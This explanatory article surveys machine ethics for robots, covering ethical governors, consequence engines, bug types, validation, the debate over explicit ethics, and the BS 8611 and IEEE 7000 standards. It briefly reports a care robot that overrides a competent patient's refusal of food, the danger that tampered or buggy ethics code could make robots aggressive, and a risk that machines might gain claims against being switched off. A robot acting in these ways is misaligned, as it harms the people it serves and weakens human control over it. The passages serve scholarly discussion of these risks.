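# Programming Ethical Behaviour into Robots, and How Software Bugs Produce Unethical Results

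## What it means to program ethics into a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in the physical world under software control. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, factory arms and care robots. Programming ethics into a robot means writing that software so that the machine's behaviour takes account of people's safety and values such as their privacy, dignity and freedom to choose. Researchers call this field machine ethics. In *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues distinguish it from the larger field of robot ethics, which concerns how the people who design, make and operate robots ought to behave.

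The first works on machine ethics were philosophical, and working machines have been slow to follow. By 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics. Such robots run on ordinary software, which can contain bugs. A bug in the code that evaluates right and wrong can make a robot ignore or injure the people it was supposed to protect.

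### From sensors to motors

Most robots run a loop that engineers call sense-plan-act. Sensors take readings, and software uses them to estimate what is nearby. A planner then selects an action, the motors carry it out, and the loop repeats. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) uses this loop as the starting point for his ethical robots.

Robots usually plan in layers. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that fetches a beer. The top layer sets the goal of getting the beer from the fridge. The layer below breaks the goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening its door. The lowest layer turns each task into motor actions, such as moving forward or raising an arm.

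None of these layers has to contain any ethics, but designers can add an ethical layer, which is any part of the software that judges possible actions by ethical criteria before the robot carries them out. The simplest kind is a governor, which permits or forbids actions. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an arrangement in which the robot's planner submits each plan to the governor and proceeds only with approved ones. Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer between the tasks and the motor actions, because that level of detail best suited the rules they were using. A rule about harm can apply to "move to the fridge", for example, but usually not to "raise the arm" on its own. Keeping the layer separate also lets engineers check it without checking the whole robot.

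A governor can only reject what the planner proposes. If a person is walking towards a hole and the planner has proposed only tasks involving the beer, rejecting them all will not keep the person out of the hole. Bremner and colleagues therefore designed their layer to generate its own tasks, such as stepping into the person's path.

To judge an action in advance, the software must also predict the results. One solution is a consequence engine, an ethical layer that simulates each possible action and compares the predicted results. The version Winfield describes runs in parallel with the ordinary control loop. Its simulator contains models of the world and its physics, the robot, and others around it, along with an exact copy of the robot's real controller. An evaluation function, which is a formula or rule, then scores or ranks each predicted result to provide a basis for choosing an action.

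A robot with a consequence engine senses, proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, evaluates the results, selects one action and moves. Good rules at the evaluation step don't help if an earlier step has gone wrong. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot must first detect that a person is at risk, and that the size of the risk depends on context. For example, a frail person is in more danger than a fit one, and a nurse in the room also changes the risk. They consider this kind of perception difficult even in a controlled laboratory.

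### Implicit and explicit ethics

Many machines behave acceptably without any ethical layer. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain, and most of the field has adopted his terms.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey, whose use in Qatar reduced the exploitation of children as riders, although the robot only rides.

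An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically ones about safety or security. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example. Its designers worked to ensure that passengers arrive safely, but the software does not reason about why passengers matter.

An *explicit ethical agent* uses ethical information about its situation to decide what to do. Bremner and colleagues built a laboratory robot of this kind. It predicts when a second robot, standing in for a person, is heading for a dangerous object, compares the possible responses under a set of ethical rules, and walks over to intercept.

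A *full ethical agent* can make and justify ethical judgements, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human, and no existing robot comes close. A care robot of this kind could decide for itself what counts as right and wrong, which is how *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines the category.

A robot's builder must choose between implicit and explicit ethics. In a robot with implicit ethics, good behaviour comes from the design alone, while in one with explicit ethics, the software represents ethical considerations and compares them as it runs. Moor describes this as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics.

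A care robot whose patient refuses a medicine could be programmed with either implicit or explicit ethics. The magazine Yale Scientific uses this as an example of a case that designers can foresee, so they can write the desired response directly into the program, which would be implicit ethics. Nallur describes advisory software that handled a similar case explicitly. When a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the software gave less weight to the patient's autonomy because the patient might not have foreseen the consequences. It advised the nurse to try again, though the nurse could ignore the advice.

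The line between implicit and explicit ethics is not sharp. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) is about where it lies. The case for explicit ethics, according to Dennis and Fisher, is that robots increasingly work in places where designers cannot settle the ethics of every action in advance. Whether this justifies the added risk is disputed. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues wrote that they knew of no explicitly ethical machine in real-world use.

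### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the terms that most researchers use for the possible sources of a robot's explicit ethics.

In a *top-down* approach, programmers translate an ethical theory or a code of conduct into instructions. The theory may be deontological, judging an action by whether it fits certain rules or duties, or consequentialist, judging an action by its results. The robot then behaves predictably. The translation is the weak point, because people rarely state their moral knowledge precisely enough for a program, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that some of it may get lost or distorted.

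In a *bottom-up* approach, people supply examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and the software learns a pattern from them, so nobody has to write down a rule. But the software may learn a different rule from the one they intended, or give unreliable answers in situations unlike any of the examples.

A *hybrid* approach combines the two. The software might learn from data how much people value various outcomes, then apply a hand-written theory to those values. Dennis and Fisher expect top-down systems to be easier to check, because computer scientists have long experience proving properties of programs that use explicit rules. The same techniques apply to a hybrid system if its learned ethics are expressed as explicit rules.

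### Asimov's laws as a test code

Anyone who builds a top-down robot needs a code of ethics to put in it. Several experimenters have used the one that Isaac Asimov made up for a science fiction story, "Runaround", in 1942. Slightly shortened, his three laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
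3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The experimenters do not think real robots should run on these laws. Moor observes that a robot which applied the First Law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might obstruct many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. The laws also provide no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one. Bremner and colleagues mention this objection but still use the laws. According to Winfield and colleagues, nobody has seriously proposed that real-world robots should be "three-laws safe".

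Experimenters use Asimov's laws because there is no agreed code of ethics for robots, even for simple situations, and they need some rules to show that an ethical layer can enforce rules. Asimov's laws are short and familiar, already concern robots and humans, and come in a fixed order of priority. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) covers how to enforce a set of rules once somebody has established it, and leaves the choice of rules to others. Newer work still uses the laws as a point of comparison. For example, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes them among the many codes it compares.

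### Three ways to get an unethical result

Before programmers write code, someone should produce a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. A bug is a defect that makes a program deviate from its specification or from what its programmers intended.

Moor describes an imaginary program that he calls the Goodman agent, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The program compares dates, and its programmers stored each year as two digits to save space. It works correctly until 2000, but then treats new dates as earlier than those of the late twentieth century, because 01 is a smaller number than 99. Its effects on people change from good to bad, although nobody has changed the code.

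Bugs are only one way a robot can go wrong. Suppose a robot reminds a patient who lives alone to take her medicine. One evening she faints in her chair before taking a heart tablet. The robot reminds her twice, gets no answer, and returns to its charging dock without calling anyone. There are at least three possible explanations.

*The company chose the wrong values.* Nurse visits cost money, so the managers asked for a robot that gives reminders and never calls anyone. The specification accurately describes what they asked for, and the code follows it.

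The designers chose the right values but specified them wrongly. They wanted the robot to call a nurse when a patient missed an important dose, but also to leave the patient in peace once she had refused. To program this, they defined refusal as not answering within ten minutes. That definition works for a patient who is annoyed with the robot, but it also counts an unconscious patient as having refused. This is a specification error, meaning that the requirement itself is wrong and the code implements it correctly.

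*A programmer coded a sound specification wrongly.* This time the designers rated the risk of missing each medicine from 1 to 5, and required the robot to call a nurse if the patient did not answer and the risk was 3 or more. The programmer typed the wrong comparison sign:

```
if risk >= 3: call_nurse()    # what the specification requires
if risk < 3:  call_nurse()    # what the programmer typed
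```

The robot does not alert anyone when a patient misses a heart tablet rated 5, but it calls a nurse over a missed vitamin pill. The correct line of code and the faulty one are both valid, so the computer runs either without reporting an error.

An observer in the room that evening could not tell which explanation was true, and each requires a different repair. The managers would have to change what they want, the designers would have to rewrite their definition of refusal, or the programmer would have to correct one comparison.

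### Verification and validation

Engineers check software in two ways. Verification means checking that the code meets its specification, or, in the definition Dennis and Fisher quote, "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements". Validation means checking that the specification is the right one. Verification would find the wrong comparison sign in the medicine robot. But the robot that never calls anyone and the one that takes silence for refusal would both pass verification, because their code does exactly what the specification requires. Only validation could find those faults, for example if a nurse read the ten-minute rule and asked what happens when a patient has collapsed.

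Even specialists can miss such a problem, as Dennis and Fisher report from a system of their own. The software controlled a smart home. If there was a fire in the dark, they intended it to evacuate the house and turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. For its ethics they used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, since lights consume resources.

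That small negative number made "lights on" a bad consequence. Having the lights on was also the means by which people would see, leave the house and reach safety, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. The software had applied the principle correctly, but its makers had made a mistake in describing the situation. They could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer part of the chain leading to the evacuation. They argue that many people would have approved the original description without seeing the problem, so they reject the idea that approval by the people affected is enough to make an ethical system correct.

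A system can also pass verification without any validation. Dennis and Fisher report that whenever the ethical layer of the robot that used Asimov's laws selected a task that broke the Third Law, every other available task broke the First or the Second. This confirmed that the code followed Asimov's order of priority. They state that they did not test whether that order matched the values of the people concerned.

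Validation poses a further problem in ethics that it does not pose in most engineering. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare the task with image recognition, where a tester can check the software's answer against a fact, such as whether a picture shows a giraffe. With moral choices, people disagree about the right answer and about how to choose a standard for judging answers.

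## Deciding how much moral judgement to give the robot

People often disagree about moral questions, so a robot's designers must decide which ones the robot will answer itself. They have three basic options. They can set fixed limits that the robot never weighs against anything else. They can build an explicit ethical agent, which weighs ethical considerations as it runs. Or they can have the robot refer hard cases to a person.

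An elderly man might ask his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. A robot with fixed limits might refuse every glass after the third. One that weighs considerations would compare his right to choose with the likely harm to his health, and one that refers hard cases would call his doctor. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give the wine example in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, and they doubt that anyone should build robots to do this kind of weighing.

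### Fixed limits, weighing and referral

Fixed limits are enough for many machines. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, give the example of a cash machine, which pays out only against a valid card and PIN, and only up to a set amount. Its designers had to think about fraud, but the machine only follows their rules. Even a complicated system can work this way. Detecting a person who walks into an automated factory may be hard, but if the only moral concern is that everything must then stop, the software can follow a fixed rule.

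Fixed limits are not enough when a job has what Cave and colleagues call moral complexity. Ethicists cannot write one fully specific rule for such a job, and its situations are too varied for designers to list in advance. Care work often meets both conditions, because the duty to protect a patient's health competes with the duty to respect the patient's choices, and the right balance depends on the details. Fixed limits can also be inadequate when the robot has uncertain information. For example, a robot that detects a possible fall has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real fall.

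In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan describe three kinds of case in which a robot may need to weigh ethical considerations. First, doing nothing may allow harm, as when someone falls into a river beside a robot whose only rule is not to push people in. Second, protecting one person may conflict with protecting another, as when a robot triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone. Third, safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse a medicine. They add that a robot needs to weigh these considerations only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

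Where a person is already present, referring the decision to them is often the natural choice. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, analyses the caller's breathing and speech for signs of a heart attack and advises the human operator, who decides what to do. Some builders of ethical robots also want people to keep certain decisions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight researchers and commentators. Two of them, Susan and Michael Anderson, build care robots that learn ethical principles from examples, but would not let a machine act alone in any area where there is no consensus on the right behaviour.

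Referring a moral question to a person takes time, and the person may not be ready. Ben Byford, another of the eight, cites research suggesting that it is too optimistic to expect people in a self-driving car to stay alert. Fabio Fossa points out that a machine that freezes whenever it meets a moral question would no longer be autonomous and would lose much of its appeal.

Designers can also combine these options. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Adam Poulsen gives the example of an autonomous wheelchair. Its fixed limit is that it must stop when its sensors detect something too close. Within that limit, the software can let an impatient user take over the steering and speed, because independence matters to them. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and returns to autonomous mode. Poulsen would always put the fixed limit first, and would not let a surgical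 robot weigh ethics at all, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient. In an earlier study with 102 participants, he found that a care robot designed to respect each user's values was acceptable and usable, though this doesn't show that such a robot would be safe.

### The case against explicit ethics, and the replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons researchers give for building robots with moral reasoning and find them all inadequate. They put the burden of proof on the builders and argue that commercial development should not proceed until the builders have given good reasons.

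One argument the critics attack is that such robots are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and other places where their actions matter morally. The critics answer that almost any machine can hurt someone, even a toaster, which does not need moral reasoning. They also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti is in a morally charged situation during every call, but the operator has the moral role. Formosa and Ryan accept the point about toasters but deny that it applies to every machine. Fossa replies that Corti lacks a moral role only because a person still does part of the job, and that a company that automated the operator's whole job would automate the moral part too. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethics is not inevitable, but he calls their demand for a halt premature because commercial development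 had not begun in 2019.

The most important disagreement is over safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the way to prevent harm is to make machines safe. A lift door that might close on someone needs a sensor, and moral reasoning would add nothing. They say engineers should call a robot safe if safety is the goal.

Fossa replies with the case of a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating, but her care robot keeps feeding her, without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would think it was doing something wrong. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons add that the right action sometimes causes harm, as when a robot pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a car.

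Other critics have argued that a robot that cannot save two people at once needs to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan agree that greater capability would make such cases rarer, but they expect some to remain, in which something must determine whom to save first. These replies show that safety and ethics are different, but not that the robot must weigh the moral considerations itself, because a designer could give Fossa's robot a fixed rule to stop feeding a patient who competently refuses food.

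Supporters also expect explicit ethics to help robots cope with complex surroundings and earn the public's trust. The critics see a contradiction in expecting a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. Poulsen replies that people trust other people who are unpredictable. The Andersons say that in their projects a learned principle has guided the robot acceptably even in unanticipated situations, and that the robot can cite this principle to justify what it did. Winfield is more doubtful, arguing in Poulsen and colleagues that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity is no special reason for explicit ethics. He also points out that nobody has run the field trials that would show whether ethical robots gain more trust. He thinks an owner is more likely to trust a robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" and then does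 what it said it would.

Another supposed benefit is that ethical robots could prevent people from misusing machines. The critics imagine a car with a breathalyser that refuses to start for a drunk driver, who in this case is a woman escaping domestic violence. A strict rule would leave her in danger, while a program that weighs the consequences might start the car and let her kill two other people. Poulsen answers that a breathalyser should never weigh ethics.

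The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks preventing misuse is a bad reason to build ethical robots, since people can misuse almost any object. In the wine example, she thinks the right response depends on what the robot is for. If the man has accepted a robot to look after his health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is only an extra pair of hands, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its user points it at. But if he is dying and the robot's job is to keep him comfortable, the damage to his health may hardly matter. Neely thinks a care robot might benefit from moral reasoning because it could take all of this into account. Her examples also show how much designers can settle beforehand by defining the robot's job.

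Some researchers hope that machines will reason about morality better than people do, or at least teach people about it. The Andersons argue that evolution has biased humans towards themselves and their own groups, and that engineers can build machines without this bias. Winfield replies that the few laboratory robots with explicit ethics are in no sense better than humans at moral reasoning. He values them as scientific models of moral behaviour. That is a good reason to build them in a laboratory, but not to sell them.

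### Amanda Sharkey's argument for keeping robots out

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let safe robots work in morally charged places, but the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey would keep robots out of some of those places. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she reviews the working systems and finds that each handles only a narrow task. One robot keeps other robots out of a hole, another decides whether to remind a patient about medicine, and a governor for military robots has run only in constrained simulations.

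Sharkey also objects to the word "ethical". She thinks it would be more accurate to call the robot that guards the hole a safety system, and the medicine robot a patient reminder. She worries that if people believe a robot is ethical, they may put it in charge of decisions it cannot handle, and forget that the humans who built and deployed it are still responsible.

In her view, a job needs a morally competent decision-maker when the situation is ambiguous, depends on social context and has no single correct answer. Her examples include minding children, caring for older people and tending a bar, since a bartender has to judge whom to stop serving. She accepts that trying to program ethics may improve our understanding of it, but thinks it is more responsible to limit where people use robots.

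The Andersons answer this kind of argument by saying that there are too few human carers. An older person who wants to stay at home may have to choose between a robot and nobody, and the Andersons think a robot is better if its builders can ensure that it behaves ethically. Formosa and Ryan treat worries about care robots and military robots as reasons for caution in those areas, not as reasons to reject ethical robots in general.

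Part of Sharkey's evidence is out of date. In 2017 she pointed out that robots did not reliably understand spoken orders, and language models have since solved much of that problem. But a robot that understands an order may still be unable to judge whether a child deserves punishment, and her argument about human responsibility applies however capable the robot is. Sharkey also adds the option of not giving the job to a robot, which designers can overlook.

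### Four risks, and Winfield's change of mind

Cave and colleagues support research on ethical machines, but they identify four risks:

1. *Failure and corruption.* Faulty perception can mislead even sound reasoning, and hackers, malicious designers or coding errors can corrupt the reasoning itself. A small mistake may become a serious problem when a manufacturer repeats it in every vehicle it sells.
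2. *Imposing one set of values.* Some philosophers think that every moral question has an answer. In mathematical terms, they believe in a total ordering of actions, so that any two can be compared. Others believe in only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of actions have no ranking. If they are right, a program that must always choose will sometimes follow its programmers' preference where ethics gives no answer, and a large fleet will spread that preference across many cultures.
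3. *Creating machines with moral claims on us.* The abilities that let a machine reason about morality might also give it interests that people would have to respect. It might then be wrong to switch it off. Cave and colleagues think it unlikely that the machines of 2018 could suffer.
4. *Weakening human responsibility.* People who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them, or never learn it.

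Having the robot refer difficult cases to people also puts human responsibility at risk. If the robot handles all the ordinary cases, people must make the hardest decisions at short notice and with little practice. Cave and colleagues compare this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. A hospital that relies on referral would therefore need staff who still make ordinary decisions of the same kind.

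Winfield's own work made him take the risk of corruption more seriously. He and Dieter Vanderelst had shown that changing less than one line of code could turn a helpful laboratory robot into a competitive or aggressive one. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure.

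He described three dangers. A dishonest manufacturer could add unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. If the ethics settings are adjustable, a user or technician could choose harmful ones, deliberately or by mistake. The most serious danger, in his view, was that hackers could change the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Engineers can remove the adjustable settings and encrypt the rules, but he did not expect encryption to stop the most determined attackers. He concluded that there were "very serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

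Winfield was still defending the research in 2019. His argument is mainly about deliberate tampering, which is a risk for any robot's software. He argues that explicit ethics is different because a few rules control so much of the robot's behaviour. An attacker would need to change only a few lines of code, and an accidental bug in those lines could do similar damage.

### Weighing the protection against the added bugs

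An ethical layer can prevent some harm, but it also adds code that can fail. How much a failure matters depends on what the layer can do. If a governor wrongly permits everything, the robot is no worse than it would be without one, unless people have come to rely on the governor. If the governor wrongly forbids everything, the robot stops working, which may be harmless in a factory but not in a patient's home. A layer that can start actions itself can do more good than a governor, but a bug in it can send the robot towards someone it should have left alone.

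An ethical layer that rarely makes mistakes can still cause more injuries than it prevents, because a robot makes far more ordinary decisions than emergency ones. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots meets 200 emergencies a year, each of which would injure someone if the robot did nothing. A layer that works in 90% of them prevents 180 injuries. Suppose also that each robot makes 100 ordinary decisions a day, and the layer causes a wrong action in one out of every 100,000. The fleet makes 36.5 million ordinary decisions a year, so the layer causes 365 wrong actions. If half of those injure someone, it causes slightly more injuries than it prevents. Designers therefore need to know how often the layer causes wrong actions in ordinary operation, as well as how often it prevents injuries in emergencies.

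Poulsen's rule of putting fixed limits first reduces this danger because it stops the ethical layer from overriding a limit when it decides wrongly, but it also blocks correct decisions that conflict with a limit. For example, a robot with a fixed rule against pushing people could not push the Andersons' child out of the path of the car. Designers have to decide whether such rescues are common enough, and the robot's perception reliable enough, to justify an exception.

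Cave and colleagues say that ethical reasoning might make some systems more resistant to error, but they warn that the reasoning itself may be especially vulnerable. In 2019 there were no accident records to test this against, because robots with ethical reasoning had not left the laboratory.

### Questions to ask about a particular job

Designers can narrow the choice by asking four questions about the job:

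1. *How varied are the situations?* If designers can list them, or write one rule that covers them all, fixed limits are enough.
2. *How quickly must the robot act?* If it has only a fraction of a second, it cannot consult anyone.
3. *What would an error cost?* The answer should include the number of robots that would make the same error. The higher the cost, the stronger the case for fixed limits, for a human decision or for not using a robot.
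4. *Can the robot reach a person who is ready to decide?* Someone who answers the phone but knows nothing about the patient may not be much help.

The table applies these questions to four of the jobs discussed above.

| Job | Situations | Time available | Cost of an error | Person available | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping factory machines when someone enters | One | Very little | Serious injury | Too slow | Fixed limit |
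| Spotting heart attacks in emergency calls | Fairly similar | Short | Possible death | Operator already on the line | Person decides |
| Bringing drinks to a care patient | Varied | Minutes | Usually small, sometimes serious | Doctor or nurse by phone | Weighing within fixed limits, with referral for cases the doctor has named |
| Steering a driverless car in an unavoidable collision | Varied | A fraction of a second | Possible deaths, repeated across a fleet | No | Disputed |

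The Andersons suggest the kind of referral used in the care patient example. A doctor might tell the robot to call if the man drinks more than a certain amount of alcohol, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or conflict with his medicines. The doctor makes the difficult judgement in advance, so the robot only has to count the drinks.

The driverless car is a harder case because it faces too many different situations to list and has no time to ask a person what to do. Formosa and Ryan conclude that the car has to make the moral choice itself. They describe a simple version that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer. They think engineers could probably build it already, but treat whether anyone should as a separate question. Winfield's doubts apply to this kind of machine.

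Alejandro Rosas proposes a different solution in Poulsen and colleagues. He would let the law determine what a car must do in such a collision and have programmers build that in as a fixed rule, so the car only has to work out the facts. This would remove the code that weighs one life against another. But lawmakers would first have to answer the moral question, and someone would still have to state their answer precisely enough for a program to follow.

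## Writing the ethical requirement so that a program can apply it

Once designers have decided which moral questions a robot will handle, someone has to write down the answers precisely enough for a program to follow. "Deliver supplies without harming anyone" is a sensible goal for a hospital delivery robot. But a program cannot check it until somebody has said what counts as harm, and how much delay is acceptable to avoid it. The work has six steps:

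1. List everyone the robot can affect.
2. List the ways it could harm them.
3. Ask those people what matters to them.
4. Rank or weigh their answers.
5. State the result as conditions that a program can check.
6. Write scenarios, each with the answer the robot should give.

Two standards cover much of this. BS 8611, from the British standards body BSI, is most useful for the first two steps, and IEEE 7000, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, for the next three.

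### Listing the people and the harms

A delivery robot affects more people than the nurses who send it out. It shares corridors with patients on crutches and visitors who have never seen it before, and it may change the porters' jobs. Designers who think only about collisions will miss some of the harm it can do.

BS 8611 is a guide to finding such harms. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaced the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023. BSI (2023) describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they include psychological and social hazards. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote the 2016 edition, which defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental ..." and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely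 people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards and risks, including deception, loss of privacy and loss of employment, in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental.

The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) describes how designers use the list. For each hazard, a table gives the risk, a way to reduce it and a way to check that the reduction works. One hazard is a robot that trusts a person it should not, which could let someone malicious or incompetent control it. The table suggests building in a model of appropriate human control and checking it through software verification and expert guidance. The 2016 edition also gave a general benchmark that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same job, so the delivery robot would be compared with a porter.

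Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories and lets parents watch their child through its cameras. They rated each risk high, medium or low and proposed a remedy. To discourage obsessive play, for example, the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. They considered the risk of parents relying on the bear as a child minder so serious that they suggested removing that function. They also found hazards that the standard had not listed, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents. BSI's proposal for the 2023 revision of *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* warns that the remedies in the guide may not be enough in every situation.

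A more systematic search can find harms that a checklist misses. In *EHAZOP* (2024), a team applied guidewords such as "more" to the functions of an assistive robot, asking what could go wrong if the robot did more than its user expected. For one social function, this word alone revealed seven ethical hazards. Most participants thought they could have found four without the method but would probably have missed the other three. That is only their opinion, but the method takes little effort to try. For the delivery robot, "more" might suggest a robot that keeps taking its right of way until patients are afraid to use the corridor.

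Manufacturers cannot use BS 8611 as a certificate. The foreword to the 2016 edition ruled out claims of compliance, and the 2023 edition is still a guide.

### Asking people what matters

IEEE published IEEE 7000 in September 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). IEEE (2021) lists it as active, with no revision under way. The standard sets out five processes, in which an organisation describes how and where people will use the system, collects and ranks their values, turns those values into requirements, designs the system to reduce the risks to them, and keeps the people concerned informed.

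Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how to collect the values. The project team and a broad group of other people answer three questions, each drawn from a different moral theory:

- *Utilitarianism:* if people used the system on a large scale, which values would it help or harm?
- *Virtue ethics:* how would it affect people's character in the long term?
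- *Duty ethics:* which of the team's own principles does it affect that they want society to keep?

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question based on it. For the delivery robot, the team might answer the first question by listing faster deliveries and blocked corridors. In response to the second, a nurse might ask whether staff will visit patients less often once a machine brings their meals. In response to the third, the team might adopt the principle that a sick person should never have to step aside for a robot.

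These questions produce many answers. In three case studies, people named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways it could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them. The team then groups the answers under a few core values. It also checks each group against the law and the philosophical literature, because people rarely think of everything that a value such as privacy involves.

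Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking older customers in a clothes shop. The group that had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical issue. The other group visited the shop, where the customers cared most about getting help and minded less about privacy if they got it. This is one classroom comparison, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The comparison still suggests that designers of a hospital robot should spend time on the wards before they write anything.

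Top management and representatives of the people affected then rank the core values using seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society and whether the organisation is using people merely as a means. They also compare the ranking with the law and international agreements, and this comparison could move privacy back above helpfulness in the shop. The arrangement gives the organisation a great deal of power, because managers help decide how much a value will count even when patients added it to the list.

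Finally, the team writes an *ethical value requirement* for each aspect of a value, with a testable threshold if possible. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the machine. A help button in the shop is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to answer it, and a delivery robot that calls a nurse when it gets stuck needs a nurse who is available to help.

IEEE 7000 works best when designers know where people will use the system. The standard gives a care robot for a nursing home as a suitable case and a general-purpose camera system as a less suitable one. The standard does not define what is ethical or give specific guidance on designing algorithms, and it states that following it cannot guarantee an ethical system.

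### Weighted sums and priority orders

A ranking shows that patients' safety matters more than punctuality, but not how much more. To choose between actions, a program needs an exact rule. The rule could be a weighted sum, which gives each bad result a number and adds up the numbers. It could also be a strict priority order, which compares the actions on the most important value first and uses the next value only to break a tie.

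Suppose the designers score each harm to a person as 10 and each late delivery as 1. An option with *h* harms and *d* late deliveries has a total of 10*h* + *d*, and the robot picks the option with the lowest total. A group of patients is blocking the corridor. The robot can push through, which will hurt one of them, or it can wait, which will make other deliveries late.

| Late deliveries if the robot waits | Total for waiting | Total for pushing through | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by priority order |
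|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10 | Wait | Wait |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Tie | Wait |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | Push through | Wait |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Push through | Wait |

The weighted sum makes the robot hurt someone if the alternative is eleven late deliveries. This is not a bug, because the program correctly applies the designers' rule that one harm is as bad as ten delays. If they raise the weight of a harm to 1,000, the robot will still hurt someone to avoid 1,001 delays. A large enough weight works if the number of delays has a limit. If no decision could involve more than 50, a weight of 51 would make the sum always put avoiding harm first, as the priority order does.

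Under the priority order, the robot never accepts a harm to avoid delays, but the rule causes problems when the robot deals with risks instead of certainties. Suppose the main corridor carries a two-in-a-million risk of hurting someone, while a detour through the basement carries a one-in-a-million risk and makes the delivery late. The robot always takes the basement, because it compares delays only when the two risks are exactly equal, which they almost never are. Worse, staying in the charging dock is safer than either route, so a robot that strictly put safety first might never deliver anything.

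Designers can fix this with a threshold, for example by treating any risk below one in 100,000 per trip as zero. But choosing the threshold means deciding how much risk a punctual delivery is worth, which is the kind of judgement the priority order seemed to make unnecessary. The threshold also has to take into account how many trips the whole fleet makes. If a hospital's robots make 1,000 trips a day at just under that risk, they will hurt someone about once every 100 days.

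The robot's behaviour also depends on what each category includes. If "delay" includes blood that arrives late for an operation, a robot following the priority order will let a surgical patient die to avoid bruising someone's foot. The designers need to classify late blood as harm and separate minor harms from serious ones. A reasonable compromise is to rule out any action whose risk of serious harm is above a threshold, then use weights to choose among the rest.

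Strict priority orders have appeared in both research and policy. Dennis and Fisher describe one for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, whose priorities are to avoid harming, in order, people, animals, itself and property. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that Germany's transport ministry planned a similar rule for driverless cars. The ministry also intended to forbid cars from classifying people by features such as age or size.

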